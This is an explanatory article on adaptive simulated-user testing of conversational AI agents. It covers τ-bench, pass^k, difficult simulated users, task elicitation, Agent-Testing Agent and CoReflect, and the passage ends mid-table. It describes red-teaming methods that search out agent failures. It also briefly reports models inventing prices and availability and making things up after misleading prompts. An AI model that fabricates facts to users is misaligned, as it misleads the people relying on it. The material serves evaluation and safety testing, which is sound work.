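# Adaptive Simulated-User Testing of Language Models

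## What an adaptive simulated-user test is and how it differs from a fixed benchmark

Adaptive simulated-user testing is a method for finding the failures of conversational AI systems. One language model plays a person who wants something, such as a refund or a new flight, and talks with the system under test. Another component reads the conversations in which that system failed and writes new people or situations to make it fail again or in a different way. The method combines the older practices of benchmarking, which gives every system the same tasks so that researchers can compare scores, and red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weak points. An adaptive simulated-user test usually starts from benchmark tasks and then uses them to look for failures, as a red team would.

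### One travel assistant, four tests

Suppose an airline runs a chat assistant that can look up, cancel and make bookings. The airline forbids changes to basic economy tickets, but lets customers cancel them within a day of purchase and book another flight. How could the airline test whether the assistant handles this rule properly?

The cheapest way to test an assistant is to ask a fixed question with a stored answer. For example, the tester asks whether a customer can change a basic economy ticket, and a program compares the reply with the stored answer. The question and correct answer are the same for every assistant, so scores on a few hundred such questions are easy to repeat and compare. These scores don't show whether the assistant would apply the rule to a customer who never says "basic economy" and whose ticket type it has to look up in a record.

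A scripted conversation is closer to a real one because the assistant has to carry information from one message to the next. The tester writes all the customer's lines in advance and plays them in order, whatever the assistant replies, so every assistant sees the same customer messages. But the script fails when the assistant does something the tester did not foresee. If the assistant offers to cancel and rebook, for example, the script may have no line that accepts the offer. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) rejected scripts for *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, because a real conversation depends on what the chatbot has just said. They also rejected having people act as users, for reasons of ethics, expense and scale.

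The remaining option is a live simulated user in a fixed scenario. A language model receives a description of a customer (her name, her booking, her wish to fly on Saturday instead of Friday, her short temper) and writes each message in response to the assistant. The customer's goal, facts and manner stay the same on every run, as does the starting state of the database, but her exact words vary. The assistant has to ask for the information it needs and can reach the right result by any route. Results are noisy, since the same scenario may end in success on one run and failure on the next. The model playing the customer can also make mistakes. If it forgets that she wanted Saturday, the assistant may lose a point for an error it didn't make.

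In the adaptive version, the scenario changes too. Suppose the assistant handles most customers well but fails one who mentions a second passenger only after the cancellation has gone through. The next batch of tests then contains several customers who bring up an important fact late. The assistant, its tools, the airline's rules and the standard of success stay the same. This focuses testing on the situations where the assistant fails, including ones nobody had thought of at the start. But results for different assistants are harder to compare, because an assistant with different weaknesses would meet different tests. It is also easy to produce failures by writing customers whom no assistant could satisfy.

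### The parts and the loop

The *target* is the model or agent under test. An *agent* here is a language model that can call tools, such as a booking system, as well as talk. The *simulated user* is the language model that talks to the target. It follows a *persona*, which describes its character, manner and habits, within a *scenario*, which sets the situation, task and goal of one test conversation. A *planner* decides what the simulated user will be like or do next, and a *judge*, usually another language model, scores the finished conversation against a *rubric* of written criteria. A *rollout* is one complete run of a conversation. A *round* is one cycle of writing tests, running them, scoring them and using the results for the next tests.

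With those parts, the general loop runs as follows:

1. The tester supplies a target, a statement of what it should do, and some starting scenarios or a description from which the planner can write them.
2. The planner writes the personas and scenarios for the round.
3. The simulated user talks with the target, preferably several times per scenario, because both models can respond differently from run to run.
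4. A check throws out conversations in which the simulated user abandoned its goal or its facts. The rest are *valid conversations*, in which a competent target could have succeeded.
5. A judge, or a program where the task allows one, decides which valid conversations failed.
6. The planner reads the results, often with the transcripts, and writes the next round.
7. The loop stops when the budget runs out or new failures stop appearing. A careful tester then takes a final measurement on *held-out tasks*, which the search never touched.

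Written compactly, if $S_r$ is the set of tests in round $r$ and $R_r$ the results, the planner is a function $P$ with

$$S_{r+1} = P(S_1, R_1, \dots, S_r, R_r).$$

The designer of a fixed benchmark chooses $S$ before seeing any results from the target. Systems differ in what $P$ may change, which can be the persona, the scenario, a plan for the whole conversation, or a single turn. Some systems also skip the validity check, so a failure may come from the simulated user rather than the target.

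A simulated user can respond to the chatbot during a live conversation without the test being adaptive. VERA-MH generates new conversations on every run, but its 100 personas stay the same whatever the chatbot does, so it is not adaptive by the definition above. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) is not adaptive either. It automatically generates difficult personas from a description of what the target is supposed to do. These personas triggered dialogue breakdowns more effectively than cooperative ones, but the generator receives no information about where the target failed.

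The test's results depend heavily on the judge in step 5. Mayr and colleagues compared their judge's overall ratings with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.68 for casual chat but only 0.22 to 0.27 for conversations about a task. Belli and colleagues got better agreement by breaking the rubric into up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, with each answer determining the next. Clinicians using it agreed with one another at 0.77 on a scale corrected for chance, and they agreed with the language-model judge at least as well. The two measures are not directly comparable, but asking one model for a single overall grade looks like the weaker design.

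### τ-bench and its successors

Many tasks don't need a judge, because success can be checked in a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), named for tool-agent-user interaction, uses this approach and has become the common test bed for work on simulated users. The researchers worked at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The original version has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each, the target receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing records, while the simulated user receives an instruction that the target can't see.

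One instruction describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The right outcome is a single change to the database, the return of the bottle to her credit card, and the target's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is the product of two yes-or-no checks,

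$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the target passed on the required information. The conversation can wander as much as it likes in between.

This works only if each instruction allows a single correct outcome. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low or zero success for ambiguities. Even so, of the 40 failed GPT-4o conversations they read, 4 failed because of typos or ambiguities in the user's instruction. The check also gives full marks to a target that makes the right return without asking for the customer's confirmation, even though this breaks the policy.

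*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unambiguous database check as one reason τ-bench is suitable for studying reliability. But the check works only if the answer key is right, and often it wasn't. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks carry a warning about known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. An adaptive search that starts from these tasks could easily blame the model for failures caused by faults in the benchmark.

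The next version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gave the simulated user tools too. In its telecom tasks, the customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on or off, and the target has to talk the customer through the repair. A program assembles each task from small parts, each with a function that creates a fault, one that repairs it and one that tests whether the repair worked. The program can therefore confirm that a solution exists and that nothing short of the full solution passes. *τ²-Bench* uses 114 of the 2,285 tasks produced this way. Scenarios that a planner writes in free prose usually have no such guarantee.

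Tying the simulated user to a phone with a definite state made it more dependable. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in 16% of telecom conversations (6% critical), compared with 40% (12% critical) in the older shop tasks. Target models did about 20% worse when they had to guide a user than when they could operate all the tools themselves. Comparing these two conditions separates trouble with communication from trouble with the underlying problem.

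In March 2026, Sierra announced a third version, *τ³-Bench*, which corrected many of the older tasks and added two harder settings. *τ-Voice* moves 278 customer-service tasks to spoken calls with noise and varied accents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) sets 97 banking tasks in which the target must search 698 documents for the relevant rules and even the names of some of its tools. Its simulated user follows written conditions at critical points. For example, if the target freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. This is a handwritten version of what a planner does, except that the conditions were fixed before any target was tested.

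Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly, which is one argument for tests that change. When the telecom tasks launched in 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49%. The best model on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* leaderboard now scores 99.1%, so the test is now of little use for comparing strong models. The banking tasks leave more room for improvement. Shi and colleagues reported a best score of 25.5%, and the top entry on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard has since reached 51.3%.

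### Counting repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

A live conversation can go differently each time, so one rollout per task is weak evidence of reliability. With repeated rollouts, one can measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts succeeds. This suits work like programming, where a person can try several candidate solutions and keep the one that runs. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ succeed, which suits customer service because each customer gets one attempt.

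If a tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ of the rollouts succeed, the unbiased estimates, averaged over tasks, are

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways of choosing $k$ rollouts out of $n$. If a task has 4 successes in 5 rollouts and $k = 4$, there are five ways to choose the four rollouts. All five include a success, so pass@4 is 1. Only one leaves out the failed rollout, so pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2. The success rate, which equals both pass@1 and pass^1, is 0.8. The same five conversations can therefore be reported as 100%, 80% or 20%, so readers need to know which measure was used.

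Pass^k also shows how failures are spread over tasks, which the average does not. If a target always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its pass^1 and pass^4 are both 0.5. A target that solves every task half the time has the same pass^1, but its pass^4 is about 0.06. The GPT-4o agent of 2024 was somewhere in between on the shop tasks, with a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

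The relevant quantity for a planner is 1 − pass^k, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ tries. It rises with $k$ for any imperfect target, so a search that reruns its scenarios enough times will nearly always find a failure.

### Difficult users written by hand

A tester can make simulated users more difficult without a planner. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) used marketing research and records of real chatbot conversations to choose four difficult behaviours in advance: asking for services the target can't provide, going off on tangents, becoming impatient, and sending incomplete messages.

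Each behaviour modifies a cooperative simulated user in a different way. For unavailable services, a language model adds three requests to the user's goal that the target's tools cannot fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The tangential user is given a random persona, mixes that persona's questions or opinions into its messages, and complains if the target ignores them. The impatient user reacts when the target reports a failure or still hasn't finished after receiving all the information. Each time this happens, an outburst becomes more likely, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical to the end. Incomplete messages are either very short ("Book train, 2") or cut off in the middle.

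Any target model would fail with a difficult user who never says what he wants, so Shim and colleagues split each goal into pieces of information and track which ones the user has conveyed. A cut-off piece counts as unsent, so the user has to send it again. After the conversation, another model checks that the user conveyed everything essential, and if something is missing, the simulation runs again. This is a fairly strict form of the general loop's validity check.

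They tested five models on 157 τ-bench tasks, four times each. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Target | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangential | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
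| Llama-3.1-70b | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Tangential users lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users across these tasks and 89 more from MultiWOZ, an older collection of booking dialogues. The average drop was roughly 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience. The limit of 30 steps per conversation probably explains part of these drops. Users complained when targets ignored a tangent, and targets apologised far more to angry users, both of which use up steps. Shim and colleagues checked the limit and judged it sufficient in all conditions, but a company that allows longer conversations might see smaller drops.

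How difficult behaviours are implemented seems to matter more than the idea of simulating them. Shim and colleagues found that simulated users were much easier to handle when the behaviours were only described in the prompt. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded with 87.6% of prompt-only users who were both tangential and incomplete, but with 76.1% of the engineered ones. Both versions conveyed the full goal at the first attempt about 98% of the time. Nine human annotators also preferred the engineered users in about 70% of comparisons. Difficult users also helped in training. A small model trained only on cooperative conversations succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative users but 61.2% with users who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised success with the latter group to 85.7%.

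The advantage of these users over adaptive ones is that every target faces the same four behaviours, so each column of the table measures the same thing in every row. But the behaviours were chosen before testing began, so the test will miss any other weakness a target has, such as difficulty with customers who correct themselves halfway through.

### From generated questions to task elicitation

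Researchers used language models to write tests for other language models before they used them to play adaptive users. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, one model wrote test questions for another. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), by Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, added a step that uses the target's earlier mistakes. Their method works on single questions rather than conversations, but its loop is recognisably the same as in adaptive user tests.

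The test starts from a seed benchmark, an existing set of questions with known answers, and a short description of which questions belong to the subject. For truthfulness, the seed was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The target model answers the questions, and the system stores each answer, whether it was right, and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A second model, the profiler, reads groups of these records, proposes a hypothesis about how the target tends to fail, and writes a new question to test it.

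Filters then select the questions. A question must be difficult, meaning the target gets it wrong. A judge model checks whether the answer is correct, and a numerical measure of similarity in meaning keeps the collection diverse. Because of the difficulty filter, the target's failure rate on the final collection is 100% by construction and doesn't measure how often it fails in general.

The last step turns the collected questions into named weaknesses. A language model proposes descriptive features for each question and its hypothesis, and clustering removes the duplicates. The program then builds a list of features, each time adding the one that makes the whole collection easiest for another language model to predict. Brown and colleagues call the resulting plain descriptions tasks. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini tended to make things up after a prompt had repeated false statements, and Anthropic's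 Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied quantum computing too closely to artificial general intelligence in its forecasts.

The profiler wrote harder legal questions when it could see the target's chain of thought, but this made little difference for truthfulness or for judging politeness. The questions also showed *transfer*, meaning that a test found with one target still caused failures with another. Questions aimed at strong models generally worked on weaker ones, with o1-mini in forecasting as an exception. The method uses about a million input tokens (pieces of text, typically shorter than a word) to produce about 50 usable questions, and Brown and colleagues concede that the resulting sets are small and noisy compared with standard benchmarks.

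### What a conversation can expose

An adaptive simulated-user test replaces the question used in task elicitation with a simulated person and a goal. This makes each test slower and noisier, so it is only worth doing if it has some other benefit.

Some failures appear only over several turns. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, separate behaviour that becomes worrying only through repetition, such as repeatedly encouraging a user's dependence, from behaviour that appears only after a conversation has gone on for a while. Belli and colleagues make a similar point about suicide risk, which a person may mention in passing after many turns. A reply that is harmless once may be unsafe if the chatbot never offers anything else.

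Models also do worse on ordinary tasks when instructions arrive over several turns instead of all at once. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this made 15 leading models do about 39% worse on six kinds of writing and coding task, mainly because they became less reliable. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

τ-bench has a good small example of how this happens. The shop's policy lets the agent use the exchange tool only once per order, so it must collect all the items first. A customer asks to exchange "a couple of items" and describes one of them. The GPT-4o agent exchanges that item straight away, with the customer's permission, since the customer has no idea that the rule exists. The agent had the rule in its instructions and might well have recited it correctly if someone had asked. The mistake comes to light only when the customer brings up the second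 item, and by then the agent can no longer exchange it.

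## Agent-Testing Agent: listing likely weaknesses and adjusting difficulty

The planner in the airline example waited for the assistant to fail, then wrote more customers of the kind it had failed. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) describes a system that studies the target before the first conversation and lists ways the target will probably fail. It then tests each one with three conversations. The result of each conversation influences who the next simulated user is and how difficult the request is.

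### Writing the list

The system is meant for the target's own developer, who can supply the code. Planning has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the code and turns it into a graph. The nodes are states of the conversation, and the edges are the tool calls and conditions that lead from one state to another. The model looks for states the target can never reach, faulty retry logic and missing fallbacks for unusual cases.
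2. The system interviews the developer, one question at a time, about what the target is for and what matters most. It stops when it has enough information or the developer seems to have lost interest.
3. It searches for papers, datasets and bug reports about similar systems, summarises the common failures, and uses what it finds to write better search queries.
4. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, writes the list. Each entry names a weakness, the conditions that trigger it, what the target would do wrong and how this would look in a conversation. The developer then approves or revises the entries.

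One likely weakness listed for a travel planner was handling conflicting constraints. To test this, the system invented a customer with an impossible request, and the planner correctly explained why it couldn't be done. The rubric gives full marks for such an explanation; otherwise, no target could have passed the test.

Komoravolu and Mrini expect the method to work less well on proprietary or poorly documented systems, since it depends on the code. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds its list from conversations alone. A simulated user explores the target, and a language model reads the replies and extracts the rules the target appears to follow, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". Tests then check whether the target actually follows each rule. This works on any chatbot, but the list starts from rules the target happens to reveal. A method that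 reads the code might also find a faulty branch that no exploratory conversation reached.

### Three conversations and a difficulty formula

Each weakness gets its own thread, and the threads run in parallel. o3 writes a test with a persona, a goal, a tone (vague or impatient, for example), a turn limit and scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 mini plays the user until the user reaches the goal or runs out of turns. A judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5, combines these into an overall score from 1 to 10, and writes notes on what happened. o3 reads the score and notes before it writes the next test. Within a thread, the persona, wording and difficulty change, but the weakness stays the same.

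Difficulty is a number from 1 to 10. Tests up to 4 are easy, those from 4 to 7 are medium, and those above 7 are hard. The first test has difficulty 5.5. After test $i$, with difficulty $d_i$ and score $s_i$, the system calculates the next difficulty that this test alone would suggest:

$$q(d_i, s_i) = \text{clip}\left[d_i + \eta\left(2\sigma\left(\frac{s_i - 5.5}{2}\right) - 1\right),\ 1,\ 10\right].$$

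Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the expression in the inner brackets lies between −1 and 1. One test can therefore change the difficulty by at most $\eta = 3$, about the width of one category. "Clip" keeps the result between 1 and 10. A score of 5.5 leaves the difficulty unchanged, a higher score raises it, and a lower score reduces it.

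The system then takes a weighted average over all $k$ tests so far:

$$d_{k+1} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(s_i)\, q(d_i, s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w(s_j)}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-|s-5.5|/3}.$$

Suppose the target scores 8 on the first test. Then $\sigma(1.25)$ is about 0.777, the step is 3 × 0.555 = 1.66, and the next difficulty is 7.16. If the target then scores 4, the second test alone would give a difficulty of 7.16 − 1.08 = 6.09. The weights are 0.435 for the score of 8 and 0.607 for the score of 4, so the third test has difficulty (0.435 × 7.16 + 0.607 × 6.09) / 1.041, or about 6.54.

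The second test counts for more because 4 is closer to 5.5 than 8 is. Komoravolu and Mrini reason that a target with a very high score did not struggle enough to show a weakness, and one with a very low score struggled too much for the conversation to be informative. Exam designers use the similar principle that a question gives the most information about someone who has an even chance of answering it correctly.

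However, the weighting means that the lowest possible score moves the difficulty no further than an ordinary poor score, which seems wrong for a tool meant to find failures. If the target in the example had scored 3 on the second test, the third would have had difficulty 6.33, compared with 6.34 if it had scored 1, the minimum.

A more basic problem is that o3 is only asked to write a test at a given difficulty, with sample easy, medium and hard tests for each weakness as a guide. Komoravolu and Mrini did not check whether a test written for difficulty 7 was harder than one written for difficulty 5. In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, Tomikawa and Uto (2025) checked this for reading-comprehension questions. They gave GPT-4.1 mini sample questions and asked for new ones at difficulties of −2, 0 and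 2. The measured difficulties were −1.60, −1.71 and −1.29, so the requested difficulty had little effect, and adding more sample questions didn't help. A model trained specifically for the task came much closer, with −1.89, 0.32 and 2.18. These results are a reason to check o3's tests, but they may not apply to them, because inventing a difficult customer is a different task and o3 is a stronger model.

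The loop also has no step that throws out invalid conversations. If the simulated user gets its facts wrong and the score falls, the next test becomes easier. Lin and colleagues guard against such errors by having their system favour kinds of test that the target passes, because a failure may come from a defective test or a mistaken judge.

### The comparison with ten professional testers

Komoravolu and Mrini compared the system with ten professional annotators on two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. For each agent, every annotator invented three personas, played them in a chat and scored the results. The assigned task was to plan a trip to New York City with the travel planner, or to request an article on an event in the history of English from the article writer. The system used the same persona format and rubrics, with three personas per weakness. The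 last column of the table below gives the scores from a reduced version of the system that could not read the code or search the web.

| Agent | Criterion | Annotators | Full system | Reduced system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Constraint handling | 4.07 | 3.53 | 3.17 |
| Travel planner | Communication | 3.63 | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Travel planner | Overall utility | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.44 |
| Wikipedia writer | Citations | 3.53 | 3.60 | 2.24 |
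| Wikipedia writer | Completeness | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| Wikipedia writer | Style and organisation | 3.80 | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| Wikipedia writer | Overall utility | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

The full system rated the travel planner's overall utility lower than the annotators did, and the Wikipedia writer's higher. The reason is unclear because the system and the annotators each scored only their own conversations, so a lower score could mean a stricter judge or more difficult users. Having the annotators score some of the system's transcripts would have distinguished between these explanations.

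The next table lists the problems that at least one annotator reported. "People" is the number of annotators, out of ten, who reported the problem. "Score" is the system's score from 1 to 10, where a high number means the agent did well.

| Problem | Travel: people | Travel: score | Wikipedia: people | Wikipedia: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or contradicting earlier context | 7 | 7.2 | 4 | 4.3 |
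| Tone and interpersonal manner | 5 | not tested | 3 | not tested |
| Constraint handling | 5 | 6.3 | – | – |
| Structure and formatting | 2 | not tested | 6 | 7.6 |
| Speed | 1 | 6.9 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Citations | – | – | 8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy | – | – | 3 | 6.7 |
| Adapting to the persona | – | – | 1 | 6.0 |

In their abstract, Komoravolu and Mrini claim that the system finds "more diverse and severe failures than expert annotators while matching severity". The claim contradicts itself on severity, and the tables support only part of the rest.

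The system covered more categories than the annotators did, with eight against five for the travel planner and ten against seven for the Wikipedia writer. But a category reveals a weakness only if the target does badly on it. Of the five travel categories that only the system tested, the planner did well on four, scoring between 8.2 and 8.9 (ambiguous references, contradictory constraints, nonsensical input and changes of topic). Only the fifth, unsafe or illegal requests, looks like a real weakness, at 5.8. The Wikipedia writer's results support the claim better, since the system found problems with contradictory constraints (3.5) and overconfidence (5.6) that no annotator had reported.

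On a generous count, the system found three problems that the annotators missed. The annotators found three others that it did not: the tone of both agents and the formatting of travel plans. Half of the annotators complained about the travel planner's tone. The system missed this because tone was not on its list of likely weaknesses, and testing cannot add entries to that list. Komoravolu and Mrini acknowledge that expectations about tone and style are hard to list as weaknesses in advance, and they recommend having people review both afterwards.

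The tables contain little information about severity. The annotators' column counts how many people mentioned a problem, and a problem that one person found may be worse than one that seven people mentioned. The utility score is the only measure of overall quality that the system and the annotators share. The system gave one agent a lower score than the annotators did, and the other a higher one.

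The savings in time and money are much clearer. A run took 20 to 30 minutes, while the round with ten annotators took ten days. Most of that time must have gone on scheduling, since each annotator worked only eight hours, four per agent. At $20 an hour, the round cost $1,600, or $800 per agent. Komoravolu and Mrini estimate that a run of the system on one agent cost about $3. The token counts and prices they list don't multiply out to $3, but the system would still be far cheaper after any plausible correction. A developer could run it after every code change, which would be impractical with ten annotators.

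### Does reading the code help?

Komoravolu and Mrini removed the code reading and web search together to find out what they contribute. The reduced system wrote its list from the developer's goals alone. It tested six categories instead of eight for the travel planner and seven instead of ten for the Wikipedia writer. It also found one category that the full system had missed, the invention of prices and availability, on which the travel planner scored 5.0. That may be the most serious fault in either table for someone booking a holiday.

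Komoravolu and Mrini also report that the reduced system's scores had a variance of 7.15, compared with 3.23 for the full system, and conclude that its tests were less well calibrated. But 7.15 is the variance of four scores for the Wikipedia writer: 1.7 for citations, 7.8 for structure, 8.5 for context and 6.9 for accuracy. It therefore measures how much the scores differ between weaknesses, and most of it comes from the low citation score. An agent with one severe weakness and three strengths should produce a high variance. Finding out whether the reduced system is erratic would require running it several times on the same weakness.

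The rubric scores are better evidence, but they show only a narrow benefit. On average, the full system's scores were 0.33 points from the annotators' scores, and the reduced system's were 0.51 points away. Nearly all of the difference between the two systems comes from the citations criterion, where the reduced system gave 2.24 and the annotators gave 3.53. On the other six criteria, the two systems were about equally close to the annotators, and the reduced system was closer on four. Code reading and search probably help produce a longer list, but the evidence that they make the scores more accurate comes mostly from one criterion for one agent.

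### Letting the author of a test judge it

According to the method description, the reasoning agent that writes each test also judges the conversation, although the cost appendix lists judging under GPT-4.1 mini. Komoravolu and Mrini call it crucial that the same agent does both, arguing that a judge has to know what a test was for and that human annotators also score conversations they designed themselves. The argument has some force, because a judge that doesn't know a request was deliberately impossible might mark the target down for failing to fulfil it.

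A judge that knows the suspected weakness may see it whether or not it is there. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested for this bias in judges that could inspect files and run code. They added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and found unmet requirements or, when the work had failed, that it met them all. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and false reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. However, a note asserting a fault affected the judge's verdicts far more than one asking it to check for a fault. A test's stated purpose is closer to a request to check, so the effect in Agent-Testing Agent is probably smaller. The scores of 8.2 to 8.9 also show that the judge often found no sign of the suspected weakness in the target.

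Using one model in both roles can also favour a target built on that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study of machine translation, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that models that both wrote the tests and scored the answers ranked their own translations first. The bias was mostly close to zero for chat prompts in English, which is the language both agents here use.

Komoravolu and Mrini warn that language models may look for failures that stand out to language models and overlook those that bother people. The missing tone complaints are consistent with this, but the list of weaknesses left them out, so a different judge would not have found them. A simple way to test the judge would be to have it score the same transcripts twice, once with the suspected weakness included and once with only the user's goal and the rubric.

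## CoReflect: revising conversation plans and scoring criteria together

Agent-Testing Agent can't add a weakness to its list once testing has begun. *CoReflect*, which Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois described in January 2026, is meant to address this kind of limitation. After each round, a language model looks for recurring complaints in the judge's comments, then rewrites both the scoring criteria and the plans for the next conversations. The judge scores general chat assistants on how well they complete a task and how well they adapt to the person asking, with no database to check either score against.

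Over three rounds, the scores of seven models moved further apart, their ranking became steadier, and the judge agreed better with human raters. The method would probably produce the first two results even if the test didn't improve. The closer agreement with human raters is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim.

### From a persona to a plan for every turn

A CoReflect persona has a role, a language and a personality, which covers traits, tone, typical message length and quirks such as skipping pleasantries or writing in lower case. It also has a preferred response style, which describes how long, direct, technical and detailed the answers should be. This style can differ from the persona's own, so a persona that writes in fragments may still want a step-by-step explanation. The target model's personalisation score depends on how well its answers match the preferred style.

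A scenario has a title, a neutral description of the situation, a core task, an expected length and flow, and success criteria. It belongs to one of four categories: learning something, looking up information, getting a piece of work done, or talking for company or creative play.

CoReflect uses a language model to check whether each persona fits its scenario, and this check kept 953 of 1,200 pairs, or 79%. The model reads the persona's role and the scenario's title and task, but not the persona's preferences, so it can't catch a user who wants one-line replies in a scenario that requires a long explanation. The check also runs before the conversation starts, so it can't detect a simulated user who later forgets the goal. The main evidence on whether simulated users keep to their goals is a small study in which three graduate students each rated ten conversations. They gave the simulated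 user an average of 4.53 out of 5 for keeping a coherent goal.

The planner then writes a plan for the whole conversation. Each turn has a type (early, normal or challenging, for example), an intent for the user, and an instruction about what to look for in the target's reply. One published plan is for a sceptical, impatient senior developer who wants to understand photosynthesis:

1. The developer asks for an overview and a chemical formula.
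2. He asks about ATP and NADPH, two molecules that carry energy between the stages of the process.
3. He pushes for more detail on how plants fix carbon.
4. He asks for a summary, which tests whether the target remembers that he wanted a balanced equation.
5. He raises an edge case in plant physiology.

The plan sets the purpose of each turn but not its wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Google models in the system, plays the user. It receives the persona, the scenario, the plan and the conversation so far. The target receives only the messages, so it has to infer the developer's preferences from them.

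### Turning complaints into criteria

Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the judge, scoring each conversation from 1 to 5 on several criteria and giving reasons. The analyzer, which runs on the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares conversations sampled from those with high and low ratings to find what good ones have that bad ones lack. It groups similar reasons into clusters, so that only recurring faults lead to changes. It then turns the clusters into proposed changes to the rubric and conversation plans.

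Li and colleagues illustrate this with table formatting. Suppose the judge repeatedly notes that users wanted a table and got prose. If the rubric only covers whether the target adapted to the user, the judge has to decide how much this matters. The analyzer can add a criterion about format and describe what each score means. It can also change the plans so that a user asks for a table early on and returns to the subject several turns later, to test whether the target still follows the request. The final rubric includes such a criterion, called Output Structure Fit. A target scores 5 if it adapts its format perfectly and 2 if it ignores the user's cues.

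Two of the other five detailed criteria also concern personalisation: keeping to the user's preferred style throughout and anticipating what the user will need next. The remaining three concern the task: staying within the right subject, delivering complete output, and progressing from understanding the request to producing something usable.

The 953 pairs of personas and scenarios stay the same in every round. The developer asks about photosynthesis each time, but the conversation follows a revised plan and is scored by revised criteria. CoReflect can therefore find new faults in how targets treat these users, but not failures with kinds of users or tasks missing from the original set. Agent-Testing Agent has the opposite limitation, since it can invent new users but only to test weaknesses already on its list.

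### Three rounds on seven models

Li and colleagues ran three rounds with three Claude models, two Gemini models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next. Their main measure is the *spread* between models, the standard deviation of the models' average ratings:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(m_1 - m)^2 + (m_2 - m)^2 + \dots + (m_7 - m)^2}{6}}.$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_7$ are the seven models' average ratings in one round, and $m$ is their mean. If every model had the same average rating, the spread would be zero.

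Two more measures describe stability. Within-model variance is how much a model's ratings differ from one conversation to the next. Rank consistency is how closely the model rankings from different subsets of the conversations agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between models | 0.062 | 0.128 | 0.194 |
| Variance within a model | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
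| Rank consistency | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The first round was too easy to distinguish the models clearly. Every model averaged at least 4.60 out of 5, and the best was only 0.18 points ahead of the worst. The table shows the ratings for the first two rounds, where the models' scores began to diverge. Its last two columns give the ratings for progress on the task, the criterion that changed most.

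| Model | Overall, round 1 | Overall, round 2 | Task progress, round 1 | Task progress, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.78 | 4.85 | 4.74 | 4.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.71 | 4.71 | 4.54 | 4.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.71 | 4.70 | 4.54 | 4.36 |
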